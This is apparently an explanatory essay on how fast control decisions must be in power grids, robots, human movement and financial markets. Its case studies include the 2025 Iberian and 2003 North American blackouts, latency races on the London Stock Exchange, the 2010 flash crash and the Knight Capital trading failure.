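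Redispatch, the next layer, sets the cheapest mix of power stations and restores the reserves that AGC has used up. *A multilayer, multi-timescale model approach for economic and frequency control* (2020) gives its timescale as quarter-hours, and *Understanding the complexity of frequency and phase angle fluctuations in power grids* (2026) gives it as minutes to hours. The last two times in the table are order-of-magnitude figures.

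| Layer | Time | Who or what acts | What it settles for the faster layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored rotational energy | Immediate | Physics alone | How fast the frequency falls |
| Governors | Seconds | A controller at each power station | A steady frequency, slightly off normal |
| AGC | Tens of seconds to minutes | A central computer in each area | Corrections to generators' power setpoints |
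| Redispatch | Minutes to hours | Operators with optimisation software | Each generator's base output and the reserves for AGC |
| Day-ahead scheduling | A day | Traders and operators | Which stations run, and the scheduled exports in ΔP |
| Investment | Years | Companies, regulators and governments | How much spinning mass, storage and line capacity exists |

People make the routine decisions in redispatch and the slower loops above it. For the faster loops below it, they choose settings such as b and the strength of the governors' response long before any fault occurs.

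The governors have a physical deadline, but AGC is probably automated more because of the number of commands it must send than because of the speed required. A competent operator could raise a generator's output in a few minutes, and early grids relied heavily on manual intervention. However, AGC updates its commands to many generators every few seconds, day and night.

### Fast bodies under slow planners

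In robots, all the layered control loops run on timescales of about half a second or less. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Large networks of this kind compute too slowly to control a moving body directly, so designers put a smaller, faster network or controller underneath.

The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes several systems that place fast loops under slow ones. In Helix, from the robot maker Figure, a vision-language model updates the goal 7 to 9 times a second and a second network controls the movement 200 times a second. Nvidia's GR00T N1 runs a reasoning module 10 times a second and generates movements 120 times a second. In Ground Slow, Move Fast, a planner picks a target point in the camera image twice a second, a network turns that point into waypoints 30 times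 a second, and a conventional controller follows them. Figure's Helix 02, announced in January 2026, also has three layers. Its middle layer sets joint targets 200 times a second and its lowest layer sends commands to the joints' actuators 1,000 times a second, according to *Physical AI* (2026).

Neighbouring layers in these designs run at rates that differ by factors of about 5 to 25, similar to the rule of thumb. But these are update rates, and an arm whose controller computes every 5 milliseconds takes far longer to reach a new position. The upper layer is also slow for a different reason than in the steam tank. Liquid heats slowly, so little changes between updates of a slow temperature loop, but a cup can tip over between two updates of a robot's planner. *Fast-in-Slow* (2025) uses each output of the slow part to guide several steps of the fast part, which has to adjust for any changes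 in the meantime.

Separate layers are also easier to build. *LeVERB* (2025) runs a vision-language layer at 10 hertz above a movement layer at 50 hertz, which lets its developers train the movement layer without generating simulated camera images for it. In *OpenHLM* (2026), either a trained model or a person moving in a motion-capture suit can supply the upper layer's 10 commands a second. The controller below works out joint positions 50 times a second.

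Engineers can also keep layers from disturbing each other by limiting the commands that pass between them, even when the layers run at the same speed. Both layers of *HuG* (2026), a grasping system for humanoid robots, run at 50 hertz. The upper layer sends the legs only a few commands about the position of the pelvis, including a heading instead of a turning speed.

### Quick reflexes and accurate plans

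Human movement is also controlled in layers, and the fastest layers are crude. A nerve of a given thickness can hold a few thick fibres, which carry signals quickly but convey little detail, or many thin ones, which are slower but convey more. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compares two nerves that help steer the eyes. The nerve from the balance organ has about 20,000 fibres and drives a reflex with a delay of roughly 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a million much thinner fibres, and the visual loop takes roughly 100 milliseconds. In Leong and Doyle's hand-shaking test, the visual loop therefore fails at one or two shakes a second, while the reflex works at up to about 20.

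The researchers tested layering with a game modelled on mountain biking. Four participants used a steering wheel to keep a cursor on a winding trail that scrolled down a screen. In one task, a motor jerked the wheel for half a second at a time to imitate bumps. In another, the trail switched direction without bumps, and a third combined the two. People respond to bumps mainly by reflex and plan for bends, which they can see in advance. The errors in the combined task were roughly the sum of those in the separate tasks, with a correlation of 0.57. In a second experiment, the software delayed the steering, made it coarser, or did both, and the errors from the two changes also roughly added up.

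Nakahira and colleagues built a model on this additivity. A bump does harm until the rider reacts, so the reflex layer's delay counts in full. The planning layer's delay costs nothing as long as the rider can see far enough ahead. For bumps and bends of equal size, and with no delays except those in the nerves, the smallest possible worst-case error is

T_fast + 1/(2^R_fast − 1) + 1/(2^R_slow − 1)

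where T is a layer's delay in time steps and R is the number of bits it conveys per step. The two are linked by the thickness of the nerve, and the researchers use R = 0.1T in their examples. If both layers have a delay of 50 steps, the error is 50.1. If both have a delay of 3.8 steps, it is 10.4, and the best delay that they can share, 5.3 steps, gives 9.8. A reflex layer at 3.8 steps with a planning layer at 50 brings the error down to 7.2. Each layer is poor at what the other does well, and the division of labour hides both weaknesses.

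The advantage of mixing comes from the model, since nobody measured riders with uniform nerves. The evidence that the errors are additive is also thin, because it comes from four participants who sat still while they steered. On a real trail, bumps shake the head and blur the view of the next bend, and Nakahira and colleagues accept that the errors may then no longer be additive. They still apply the reasoning to machines, pointing out that a fast reflex can greatly relax the time limit on an autonomous system's slower decision-making. A person could take that slower role for the same reason.

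### How the separation fails

Layers interfere with each other when the lower one becomes too slow or the upper one too fast. Batteries, solar panels and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters that can respond much faster than a turbine. But in a large plant, a central controller sends commands to many inverters. Dall'Anese and colleagues cite plants where the controllers update every 60 to 1,000 milliseconds and communication adds 9 to 750 milliseconds. At the upper end of those ranges, an inverter plant is no faster than the governors alongside it, and the delays can make its control loop unstable. Speeding up AGC to make use of fast batteries also narrows the gap in speed between the layers, and engineers then have to include the governors' behaviour in their calculations.

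A lower layer can also reach its limit. If the steam valve is fully open and the liquid is still too cold, the temperature controller keeps raising a setpoint that the flow loop cannot reach. When the steam pressure recovers, the setpoint is far too high and the liquid overheats. Engineers call this windup and add logic that stops the outer loop from accumulating error while the inner one is at its limit.

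On the grid, a solar plant without storage can raise its output only if it has been running below what the sunlight allows. A battery can supply power until it is empty, and a data centre can cut its consumption until delayed computing jobs start to miss their deadlines. Dall'Anese and colleagues show that AGC remains stable with limits on generator output, but only if the power needed to restore balance lies within those limits. Skogestad advises engineers to use a valve or motor that may reach its limit only to control a variable that can be left uncontrolled when that happens.

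Even when the loops are well separated and have spare capacity, the slow loop may supply the wrong settings. A fast loop follows a bad setpoint as promptly as a good one. Settings made in advance depend on a forecast, and a forecast error can stay hidden until the fast loop has to act. If a day-ahead schedule leaves too little reserve, the grid runs normally until a large power station fails. The frequency then falls within seconds, but operators need minutes to order more reserve.

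## Which power-grid actions cannot wait for an operator?

Grid operators can take minutes over most decisions, but two kinds of emergency are too fast for them. A short circuit next to a large power station can throw its generators out of step with the rest of the grid in about two tenths of a second. After a large loss of generation, some customers may have to be disconnected within seconds so that the rest can keep power. Relays handle both emergencies. They also carried out the last stage of the blackouts in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, too quickly for anyone to intervene. But in both cases the trouble had begun at least an hour earlier, when people still had time to act.

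### Disconnecting a short circuit

When lightning or a tree creates a path from a high-voltage line to the ground, the current can rise to ten or more times its normal value. Relays at both ends of the line continuously measure current and voltage. If the measurements match the fault settings engineers have chosen, each relay signals a circuit breaker, a switch that can interrupt such currents. The table gives typical times for a modern 400-kilovolt line.

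| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| The relay measures the fault and identifies it | 10–30 milliseconds |
| The trip signal reaches the breaker | 5–20 milliseconds |
| The breaker's contacts separate | 20–30 milliseconds |
| The arc between the contacts goes out | 10–20 milliseconds |
| Total | About 45–100 milliseconds |

The arc can go out only when the alternating current passes through zero, which happens every 10 milliseconds on a 50-hertz grid.

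The tightest deadline often comes from the generators. A short circuit close to a power station pulls the voltage there almost to zero, so the generator can deliver hardly any power. The turbine keeps pushing, and the rotor speeds up and moves ahead of the other generators. If δ is the angle by which it leads them, then

(2H/ω₀) · d²δ/dt² = Pm − Pe

where Pm is the turbine's power and Pe the electrical power delivered, both as fractions of the generator's rating, and ω₀ is 314 radians per second at 50 hertz. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the rotor's energy could supply the generator's full rated power. With Pe at zero, the lead grows with the square of the time:

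δ = δ₀ + (ω₀ · Pm / 4H) · t²

At full power and with an inertia constant H of 4 seconds, the rotor angle increases by 11 degrees in the first 0.1 seconds and by 45 degrees in the first 0.2 seconds.

Once the breakers open, the generator can deliver power again, in proportion to the sine of the rotor angle δ. If it delivers more power than the turbine supplies, the rotor slows down. But beyond 90 degrees the sine shrinks, and at some angle the delivered power drops below what the turbine supplies. A rotor that passes this angle speeds up again and falls out of step. The critical clearing time is the longest a fault can last without the rotor falling out of step.

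Suppose the lead starts at 30 degrees and the lines can carry twice the generator's rated power, but opening the breakers removes one line and lowers that limit to 1.5 times. The breakers must open before the lead reaches 59 degrees, which gives a critical clearing time of 0.16 seconds. If H were 2 seconds, the critical clearing time would be 0.11 seconds. People in tests by Woods and colleagues took 0.21 seconds to press a button when they saw a flash they were expecting, so even an operator with a finger on the right switch would be too late.

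Operators can lengthen this window beforehand by lowering the power station's output. At half power, the same generator has a critical clearing time of 0.38 seconds. In that time, an operator could press one prepared button but could hardly work out which of several lines has failed.

Even relays can be too slow. If a breaker sticks, a backup relay has to wait long enough to confirm the failure before opening the neighbouring breakers. The fault may then last 0.2 to 0.3 seconds in total, which is too long in the full-power example. Engineers therefore calculate critical clearing times when they plan a grid, and choose faster breakers or limit a power station's output where the margin is too small.

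### Disconnecting customers

After a loss of generation, the governors described earlier need seconds to replace the missing power, and the energy of the spinning generators covers the gap until then. That energy is proportional to the square of the frequency. Setting its rate of loss equal to the missing power gives, near the normal frequency f₀,

df/dt = f₀ · ΔP / (2H)

where df/dt is how fast the frequency falls, ΔP is the missing share of power, and H is now the inertia constant of the whole grid. On a 50-hertz grid with H at 4 seconds, a 10 per cent deficit makes the frequency fall by 0.625 hertz per second, so it reaches 49 hertz in 1.6 seconds. If H is 2 seconds, it takes 0.8. The formula ignores the governors and the slight drop in demand at lower frequencies, so real falls are somewhat slower.

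Power stations begin to disconnect at about 47.5 hertz to protect their equipment, which worsens the deficit. In these examples, the frequency falls to that level in either 4 or 2 seconds.

Under-frequency load shedding is meant to stop the fall before then. Relays in substations disconnect a block of customers each time the frequency drops below another threshold. Continental Europe has at least six steps between 49 and 48 hertz, which together cover about 45 per cent of demand. The relays work without any information about what has failed. If supply is 10 per cent short of demand, a first step that removes 5 per cent of demand roughly halves the rate at which the frequency falls, and a second step of the same size roughly restores the balance.

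With an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, the frequency takes 2.4 seconds to fall from 49 to 47.5 hertz, so a person watching a frequency meter with a button for each load-shedding step might press the first one in time. With H at 2 seconds, the fall takes only 1.2 seconds, and several steps may be needed. Large deficits are also years apart, and people struggle to stay focused on a quiet display for half an hour. Pressing the button earlier would often disconnect customers unnecessarily, because governors stop most falls well above 49 hertz.

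Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, which separate them from the rotation of the grid's generators, so the grid loses inertia when they replace conventional generators. Fast batteries can make up for some of the loss if their owners program them to respond to changes in frequency.

Load shedding has also become less dependable. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the American electricity research institute EPRI, reports that over five years such schemes worldwide tended to disconnect less load than planned. Rooftop solar is one likely reason, because disconnecting a neighbourhood at noon also disconnects its solar panels, and the grid gains less than planners expected.

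### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, automatic load shedding worked as designed in Spain and Portugal, but both mainland grids still collapsed. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the panel's findings, describes the blackout as the first in Europe to result from excessive voltage.

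Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded lines supply it, while generators and shunt reactors can absorb it. Shunt reactors are large coils that Spanish operators connect and disconnect by hand.

The voltage began to vary noticeably at about 10:30, two hours before the collapse. The grid then oscillated from 12:03 to 12:08, with a swing every 1.6 seconds, and from 12:19 to 12:22, with a swing every 5 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the final report. These episodes lasted long enough for operators to respond. They reduced exports, reconnected lines, and switched a direct-current link to France to constant power. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, calls this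 last measure highly effective against oscillations. The oscillations died away, but the lower exports and extra lines left the grid lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Some shunt reactors that operators had disconnected when the voltage dipped during the oscillations were still disconnected when it rose.

Operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, according to EPRI. In one ten-minute period, they disconnected 17 reactors, connected 5 lines and twice changed the voltage setting of the direct-current link. Software that checks whether a grid could withstand its next failure typically runs every 5 to 15 minutes, so operators who switch this quickly are relying on an outdated analysis of the grid. The public reports do not document which tools the Spanish control room had.

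By 12:32, the oscillations had stopped and the voltage was below 420 kilovolts, within its normal range. The collapse took less than 90 seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
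| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, trips |

The first voltage rise came partly from large solar and wind plants reducing their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to the power they produced, whatever the voltage, so when they produced less, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Relays then disconnected generators to protect them from the high voltage. Each disconnected generator stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher and set off more relays.

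Some of these relays tripped too early. Power Magazine reports that the panel found trip thresholds below the required limits, and relays that tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief peak pass. Under the grid's rules, such trips were false activations. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age.

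Load shedding could not help, because it responds to low frequency and the frequency fell only after the generators had disconnected. An early account by ENTSO-E (2025) put the frequency at 48.0 hertz by 12:33:21. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which EPRI warns can raise the voltage further. More inertia would not have prevented the blackout either. In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal still lost synchronism, and *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), also rejects low inertia as the cause.

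Connecting more shunt reactors would have lowered the voltage. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and operators could not connect the rest by hand in the 57 seconds between the start of the rise and the first large trip. An experienced operator who expected the rise and could connect every reactor with one command might have acted in time. But if the Granada trip was the first clear sign of an emergency, only 22 seconds remained before the grid fell out of step. The voltage was more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced in the blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The European scale for classifying grid incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so none was recorded in Spain.

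Operators had slower options earlier that day. The panel's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. EPRI notes that the number of scheduled power stations able to control voltage was the lowest of 2025, and that nobody replaced one that had dropped out the night before. In recorded calls, operators discussed the shortage in the south but mentioned the market's price ranking as an obstacle to starting more plants. EPRI asks why they did not bring in hydroelectric stations, which start quickly. Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with plants in Spain, paid for EPRI's review, which predates the final report, so its criticism of the grid operator warrants some caution. The panel attributes the cascade more broadly to generators, rules and grid operation.

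The exact chain of events also remains uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that the owners of some generators had no fault recordings, so it is unknown why those generators tripped. Many events happened too close together for the panel to be sure of their order.

### North America, August 2003

Spanish operators knew the voltage was abnormal and spent the morning trying to control it. In Ohio on 14 August 2003, operators had about an hour to act on a worsening problem but did not know it existed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concludes that they could have prevented the blackout, which hit an area with about 50 million people.

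At 14:14, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working. Nothing alerted the control room, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. The computer running the software failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. Both automatically paged the company's computer staff, who restarted the main computer at 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working, and the alarms were still frozen.

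At 15:05:41, a 345-kilovolt line touched an overgrown tree and tripped while carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. Its power shifted to other lines. A second line hit a tree and tripped at 15:32:03, and a third at 15:41:35. The relays correctly disconnected all three, since each contact was a real short circuit.

American reliability rules gave operators 30 minutes after losing such a line to make the grid secure against the next loss. FirstEnergy's operators had until 15:35 to reduce the load on the remaining lines, if necessary by cutting off some customers in the Cleveland and Akron area, but they did not know the first line was out. A neighbouring company had called at 14:32 about another line that had tripped briefly and reconnected, but the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report.

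The regional coordinator, MISO, should have caught the problem, but its analysis software had failed to produce a valid result at 12:15. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to fix it, forgot to switch them back on, and went to lunch. Wrong data about another line delayed the recovery further, and the software was not fully working again until 16:04.

Two minutes later, at 16:05:57, a fourth major line tripped and the cascade began. The line had no short circuit, but its relay was set to treat heavy current and low voltage as signs of a distant fault, and the overload produced both. Between 16:10:36 and 16:10:45, lines tripped across Michigan, Ohio separated from Pennsylvania, and the Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid. Operators could not have controlled the grid by hand during those nine seconds, but they had had an hour to act after the first line was lost.

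### What needed speed and what did not

The first two rows of the table use the worked examples, and the others the two blackouts.

| Action | Time available | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a short circuit near a power station | 0.1–0.4 seconds | Machine speed |
| Shed load after losing a tenth of generation | 2–4 seconds | Machine speed |
| Connect Spain's remaining reactors | Less than 80 seconds | Automatic switching, or more reactors already connected |
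| Start more plants that control voltage in Spain | Two hours, or the night before | Preparation, and clear authority to override the market |
| Secure the Ohio grid after the first line trip | 30 minutes under the rules, 60 before the cascade | Working alarms |
| Trim trees under the Ohio lines | Months | Maintenance |

The reactors had to be switched by a physical deadline only because the grid entered the last minute with so little margin. More voltage control would have given operators time to switch them by hand, but automatic switching is an inexpensive safeguard for when margins are thin. The French grid operator automates about half of its equipment of this kind. In Sweden in 2022, a short circuit lasted 7 seconds, roughly a hundred times as long as usual, and 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession. EPRI credits them with helping to prevent a collapse. It also warns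 that such schemes need careful design, because badly placed or oversized devices can switch back and forth or cause abnormal voltages themselves.

Relays that disconnect generators at high voltage have to act without an operator because high voltage can damage equipment quickly. Slowing them down is part of the remedy, since a short delay can keep a brief peak from disconnecting a plant that the grid needs. The panel recommends that grid operators check these settings, that small solar installations stay connected through brief overvoltages, and that shunt reactors be controlled automatically. All of its recommendations are voluntary.

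## Does a market need decisions in microseconds?

The shortest deadlines in financial markets come from other traders, rather than from physics, as they do with the generators and lines of a power grid. A firm that reacts to news ten microseconds (millionths of a second) later than its rivals can lose money, even though nothing of economic importance happens in that time. This competitive deadline would disappear if every rival slowed down. Other trading deadlines would remain, but most of them allow seconds or minutes.

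### How a race starts

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Market makers are firms that post both kinds of offer and earn the difference between the two prices, called the spread. Suppose a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at £9.99 and to sell 1,000 at £10.01. Then share index futures jump in Chicago, and every fast trader can calculate that the share is now worth about £10.05.

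The offer to sell at £10.01 is now out of date. The market maker sends a message to cancel it, while other firms send orders to buy at that price. The exchange's computer processes these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buy order comes first, its sender gains 4 pence a share, or £40, and the market maker loses the same amount. Economists call this latency arbitrage, and traders call it sniping.

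If the market maker has four rivals who are just as fast, it cancels in time in only one race out of five, and loses £32 on average each time the price jumps. An ordinary trade of 1,000 shares earns it 1 penny a share, or £10. If the price jumps once for every ten ordinary trades, sniping takes about a third of the £100 those trades earn. The market maker then has to widen the spread, so investors who take no part in the races pay more to trade.

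*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares the race for speed to a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to buy faster equipment to avoid being the slow one, but because they all do, competition cancels out the advantage. Similarly, the derivatives exchange Eurex said in a 2013 presentation, *High-frequency trading*, that firms need speed to make profits and, more importantly, to avoid losses to others.

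### Measuring races in London

Ordinary market data record only the messages that changed the order book, so they leave out messages from traders who lost a race. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses data that include them. Britain's financial regulator had required the London Stock Exchange to hand over every message sent to or from traders in FTSE 350 shares during a nine-week period from August to October 2015. The 43 usable trading days contained about 2.2 billion messages. A single clock at the outer edge of the exchange's network had timed each one to the microsecond.

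The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one had to be trying to trade rather than just cancel, and at least one attempt had to succeed and one fail. The second message had to arrive too soon to be a response to the first. The exchange typically took 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest traders needed another 29 to respond. The permitted gap therefore averaged about 200 microseconds, with a maximum of 500.

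By this definition, the average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The first successful message most often beat the first failed one by 5 to 10 microseconds. The median gap was 46 microseconds and the mean 79. A person takes more than 20,000 times as long as the most common gap just to press a button at an expected signal. In about 4 per cent of races, the losing message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers changed the order.

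Races took up only 0.043 seconds of the average FTSE 100 share's trading day but accounted for about 22 per cent of the index's trading volume. Coincidence can't explain this, because if messages had arrived at random, two relevant ones would have come within 200 microseconds of each other only once or twice a day.

Six firms accounted for 82 per cent of the wins in races and more than 80 per cent of the losses. They took about 80 per cent of the shares traded in races but had posted only 42 per cent of the offers that others took. Firms outside the top six tried to cancel in about 8 per cent of the races in which they had an offer at stake, compared with 35 per cent for the top six. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that slower firms usually learn that their offer has traded before they realise it was out of date.

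The average race was worth about £2, and the winner had lost money a second later in roughly a fifth of races. Total profits came to 0.0042 per cent of all trading, or 42 pence on a £10,000 purchase. The researchers estimate that eliminating races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent. If the London rate applied to share trading worldwide, race profits would have been about $4.8 billion in 2018.

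That global figure is much less certain than the London counts. It depends on New York and Shanghai having the same rate of race profits as London, although their markets work differently. It also depends on how close together messages must be to count as a race. Limits from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds give $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion a year, and a reduction in trading costs of 7 to 42 per cent. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out futures, currencies and bonds, which have many similar opportunities.

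### What has changed since 2015

The London data are eleven years old. Newer measurements show faster reactions, but they rarely include failed orders, so they are poor evidence of how common races are.

Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) reports that in Eurex's most active products, about ten firms react to price data in less than 2,830 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The exchange's own equipment takes up at least 2,787 nanoseconds, which leaves about 43 for the firms' systems. Deutsche Börse keeps the cables to its customers' computers equal in length to within 35 centimetres, because a longer cable would delay a firm's orders.

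Some firms start sending an order before they have finished reading the message that should justify it. The price and quantity can arrive up to 100 nanoseconds after the first part of the message. If the rest of the message doesn't justify the order, the firm changes the order's destination while it is still being sent, so that a network switch discards it. In that time, a circuit matches patterns that people chose in advance, without anyone judging what a company is worth.

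In 2025 and 2026, a dispute arose over just a few nanoseconds. Slashdot's *High-Speed Traders Are Feuding* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which the French trading firm Mosaic Finance says a related technique gave rivals an advantage of about 3.2 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel about a metre. Eurex denied that the technique existed in the form Mosaic described, but from April 2026 it changed how it monitors network traffic. Market participants quoted in Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* say the change ends the practice.

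*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) covers more than a year of trading in Nasdaq-100 futures in Chicago. The exchange's computer often processed consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond of each other. Races between traders are a plausible explanation, but Maciejewski leaves the cause open. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) warns that public data show only the winners of races, so they understate the competition.

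Cryptocurrency trading has also become faster. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) found that the most common delay between the steps of two-step arbitrage trades on the Binance exchange fell from 70–80 milliseconds to less than 10, probably because of competition between arbitrageurs.

### Replacing the race with an auction

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015) argue that races result from how exchanges are designed. Exchanges treat time as continuous and process orders one at a time, so someone has to be first, even when everyone sees the news together and reacts equally well. Faster trading doesn't eliminate the profit from being first, because another race follows the next piece of news. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a price gap between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index fell from 97 to 7 milliseconds, but the profit from each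 gap hardly changed.

They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. In the earlier example, the market maker is safe if its cancellation arrives before the auction. If the cancellation arrives too late, the four rivals have to outbid each other for the market maker's shares. This pushes the price up towards £10.05, so the market maker receives close to the true value. Being 10 microseconds faster helps only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which happens once in 10,000 times.

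Defenders of fast trading point out that it has made markets cheaper to use. A 2011 study by Hendershott and colleagues, cited in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative. A market maker that can update its offers quickly takes less risk and can accept a smaller margin. But most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. Frequent batch auctions would still allow algorithmic trading and would remove only the reward for being marginally faster.

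Speed also gives market makers only limited protection in a race. In the London data, the six fastest firms lost 0.017 per cent on average on the offers that others took in races, compared with 0.019 per cent for everyone else. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) describes the standard prediction that more opportunities for sniping will attract fast traders who take offers and discourage those who post them.

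Batching also has drawbacks. *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) notes the trade-off between fairness and delay in designs that make every participant wait. If only one exchange holds auctions while the others trade continuously, its prices will lag behind theirs. A trader buying in one market and selling in another also has to wait for the auction to learn whether the first half of the trade has happened. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every five seconds until March 2020, then switched to continuous trading. A national market can therefore work without microsecond decisions, but an exchange that uses batching may later abandon it.

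For an ordinary investor, the wait itself costs little. The typical price movement over a short time t is roughly

movement = V · σ · √t

where V is the value of the trade and σ the volatility. With a volatility of 20 per cent a year, spread over 250 trading days of 8.5 hours, the value of £1 million of shares typically moves by £23 in a tenth of a second. The movement is as likely to help as to hurt. In the London data, investors paid about £317 on £1 million of trading, measured against the midpoint between the buying and selling prices. A 17 per cent reduction would save them about £54, so they would probably gain from batching if that estimate is right. A firm that trades thousands of times a day across several markets would find the delay more of a problem.

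### Errors at machine speed

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The two market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed this "flash crash" in a joint report that September.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | A fund manager's program begins to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth $4.1 billion |
| 14:41–14:44 | Fast traders who had been buying begin to sell, and the price falls by about 3 per cent |
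| 14:45:13–14:45:27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 14:45:28 | The exchange's computer pauses trading in the contract for 5 seconds |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |

The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. When fast traders passed contracts back and forth, the volume rose and the program sold faster. Within the previous twelve months, the same fund had taken more than five hours to make a sale of similar size partly by hand. The program finished in about 20 minutes.

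The five-second pause stopped the fall in the futures, but not the disorder in individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had shut themselves down when prices moved abnormally, which protected the firms but removed their offers from the market. This resembles the Spanish blackout, in which relays protected generators by disconnecting them when the grid needed them. Between 14:40 and 15:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from the shares' earlier values, some at a cent and others at $100,000 a share. Exchanges later cancelled those trades.

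The regulators' emphasis on one large sale remains controversial. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders that day intending to cancel them, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Whatever the main cause, the fund manager's staff had nine minutes between the start of the sale and the steep fall, enough time to stop the program if they had recognised the danger. In the last 15 seconds, a person could perhaps have pressed a stop button but could hardly have worked out what was happening.

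The failure at Knight Capital, a large American market maker, lasted longer. On 1 August 2012, the firm was using new software for sending orders to exchanges. A technician had installed it on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, the new orders activated a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept trading.

According to the SEC's order against Knight (2013), the faulty function turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

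Knight's staff were present and looking for the fault. From 8:01, about 90 minutes before the market opened, the firm's computers had sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the problem, but the firm had not designed these messages as alarms and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too. If the loss had built up evenly, switching everything off after five minutes would have prevented almost nine tenths of it. Eurex's *Trading Safeguards* (2021) mentions both Knight and the flash crash as background to its protections, which include price checks and quantity limits on orders.

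### Deadlines that rivals do not set

Some deadlines, such as those for hedging, would remain even if every trader agreed to slow down. A bank that has just sold a client £1 million of shares it does not own loses money if the price rises before it can buy them. By the formula above, the typical price movement is £72 in one second, £560 in a minute and £4,300 in an hour. Hedging within a minute instead of an hour removes most of the risk, and a person can act that quickly. Hedging within 10 microseconds instead of a second removes less than £72 of risk. In a crash, with volatility ten times as high, all these figures would be ten times larger. A bank with thousands of positions may still need a program because there are too many to hedge by hand.

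A risk limit is a cap on how much a firm may buy, sell or lose. The firm has to check each order against the limit before sending it, so in a latency race the check has to take nanoseconds or microseconds. In a market with an auction every second, the same check could take most of a second and protect the firm just as well. A person given a minute could check one large order in that market, but not the nearly 1,500 trades a second that Knight's system averaged.

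The deadline for stopping a faulty program depends on how quickly it can do damage. Knight accumulated unwanted positions at about $148 million a minute. A firm that could tolerate $100 million of such positions would have had about 40 seconds to stop the program, enough to press a button but probably not to work out that the program was faulty. Limiting the program to a tenth of that rate would have given staff almost seven minutes. An automatic limit on the total position could have stopped the program before anyone diagnosed the fault, and staff could then have taken as long as they needed to find it before restarting.

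## How much time does air defence leave for human approval?

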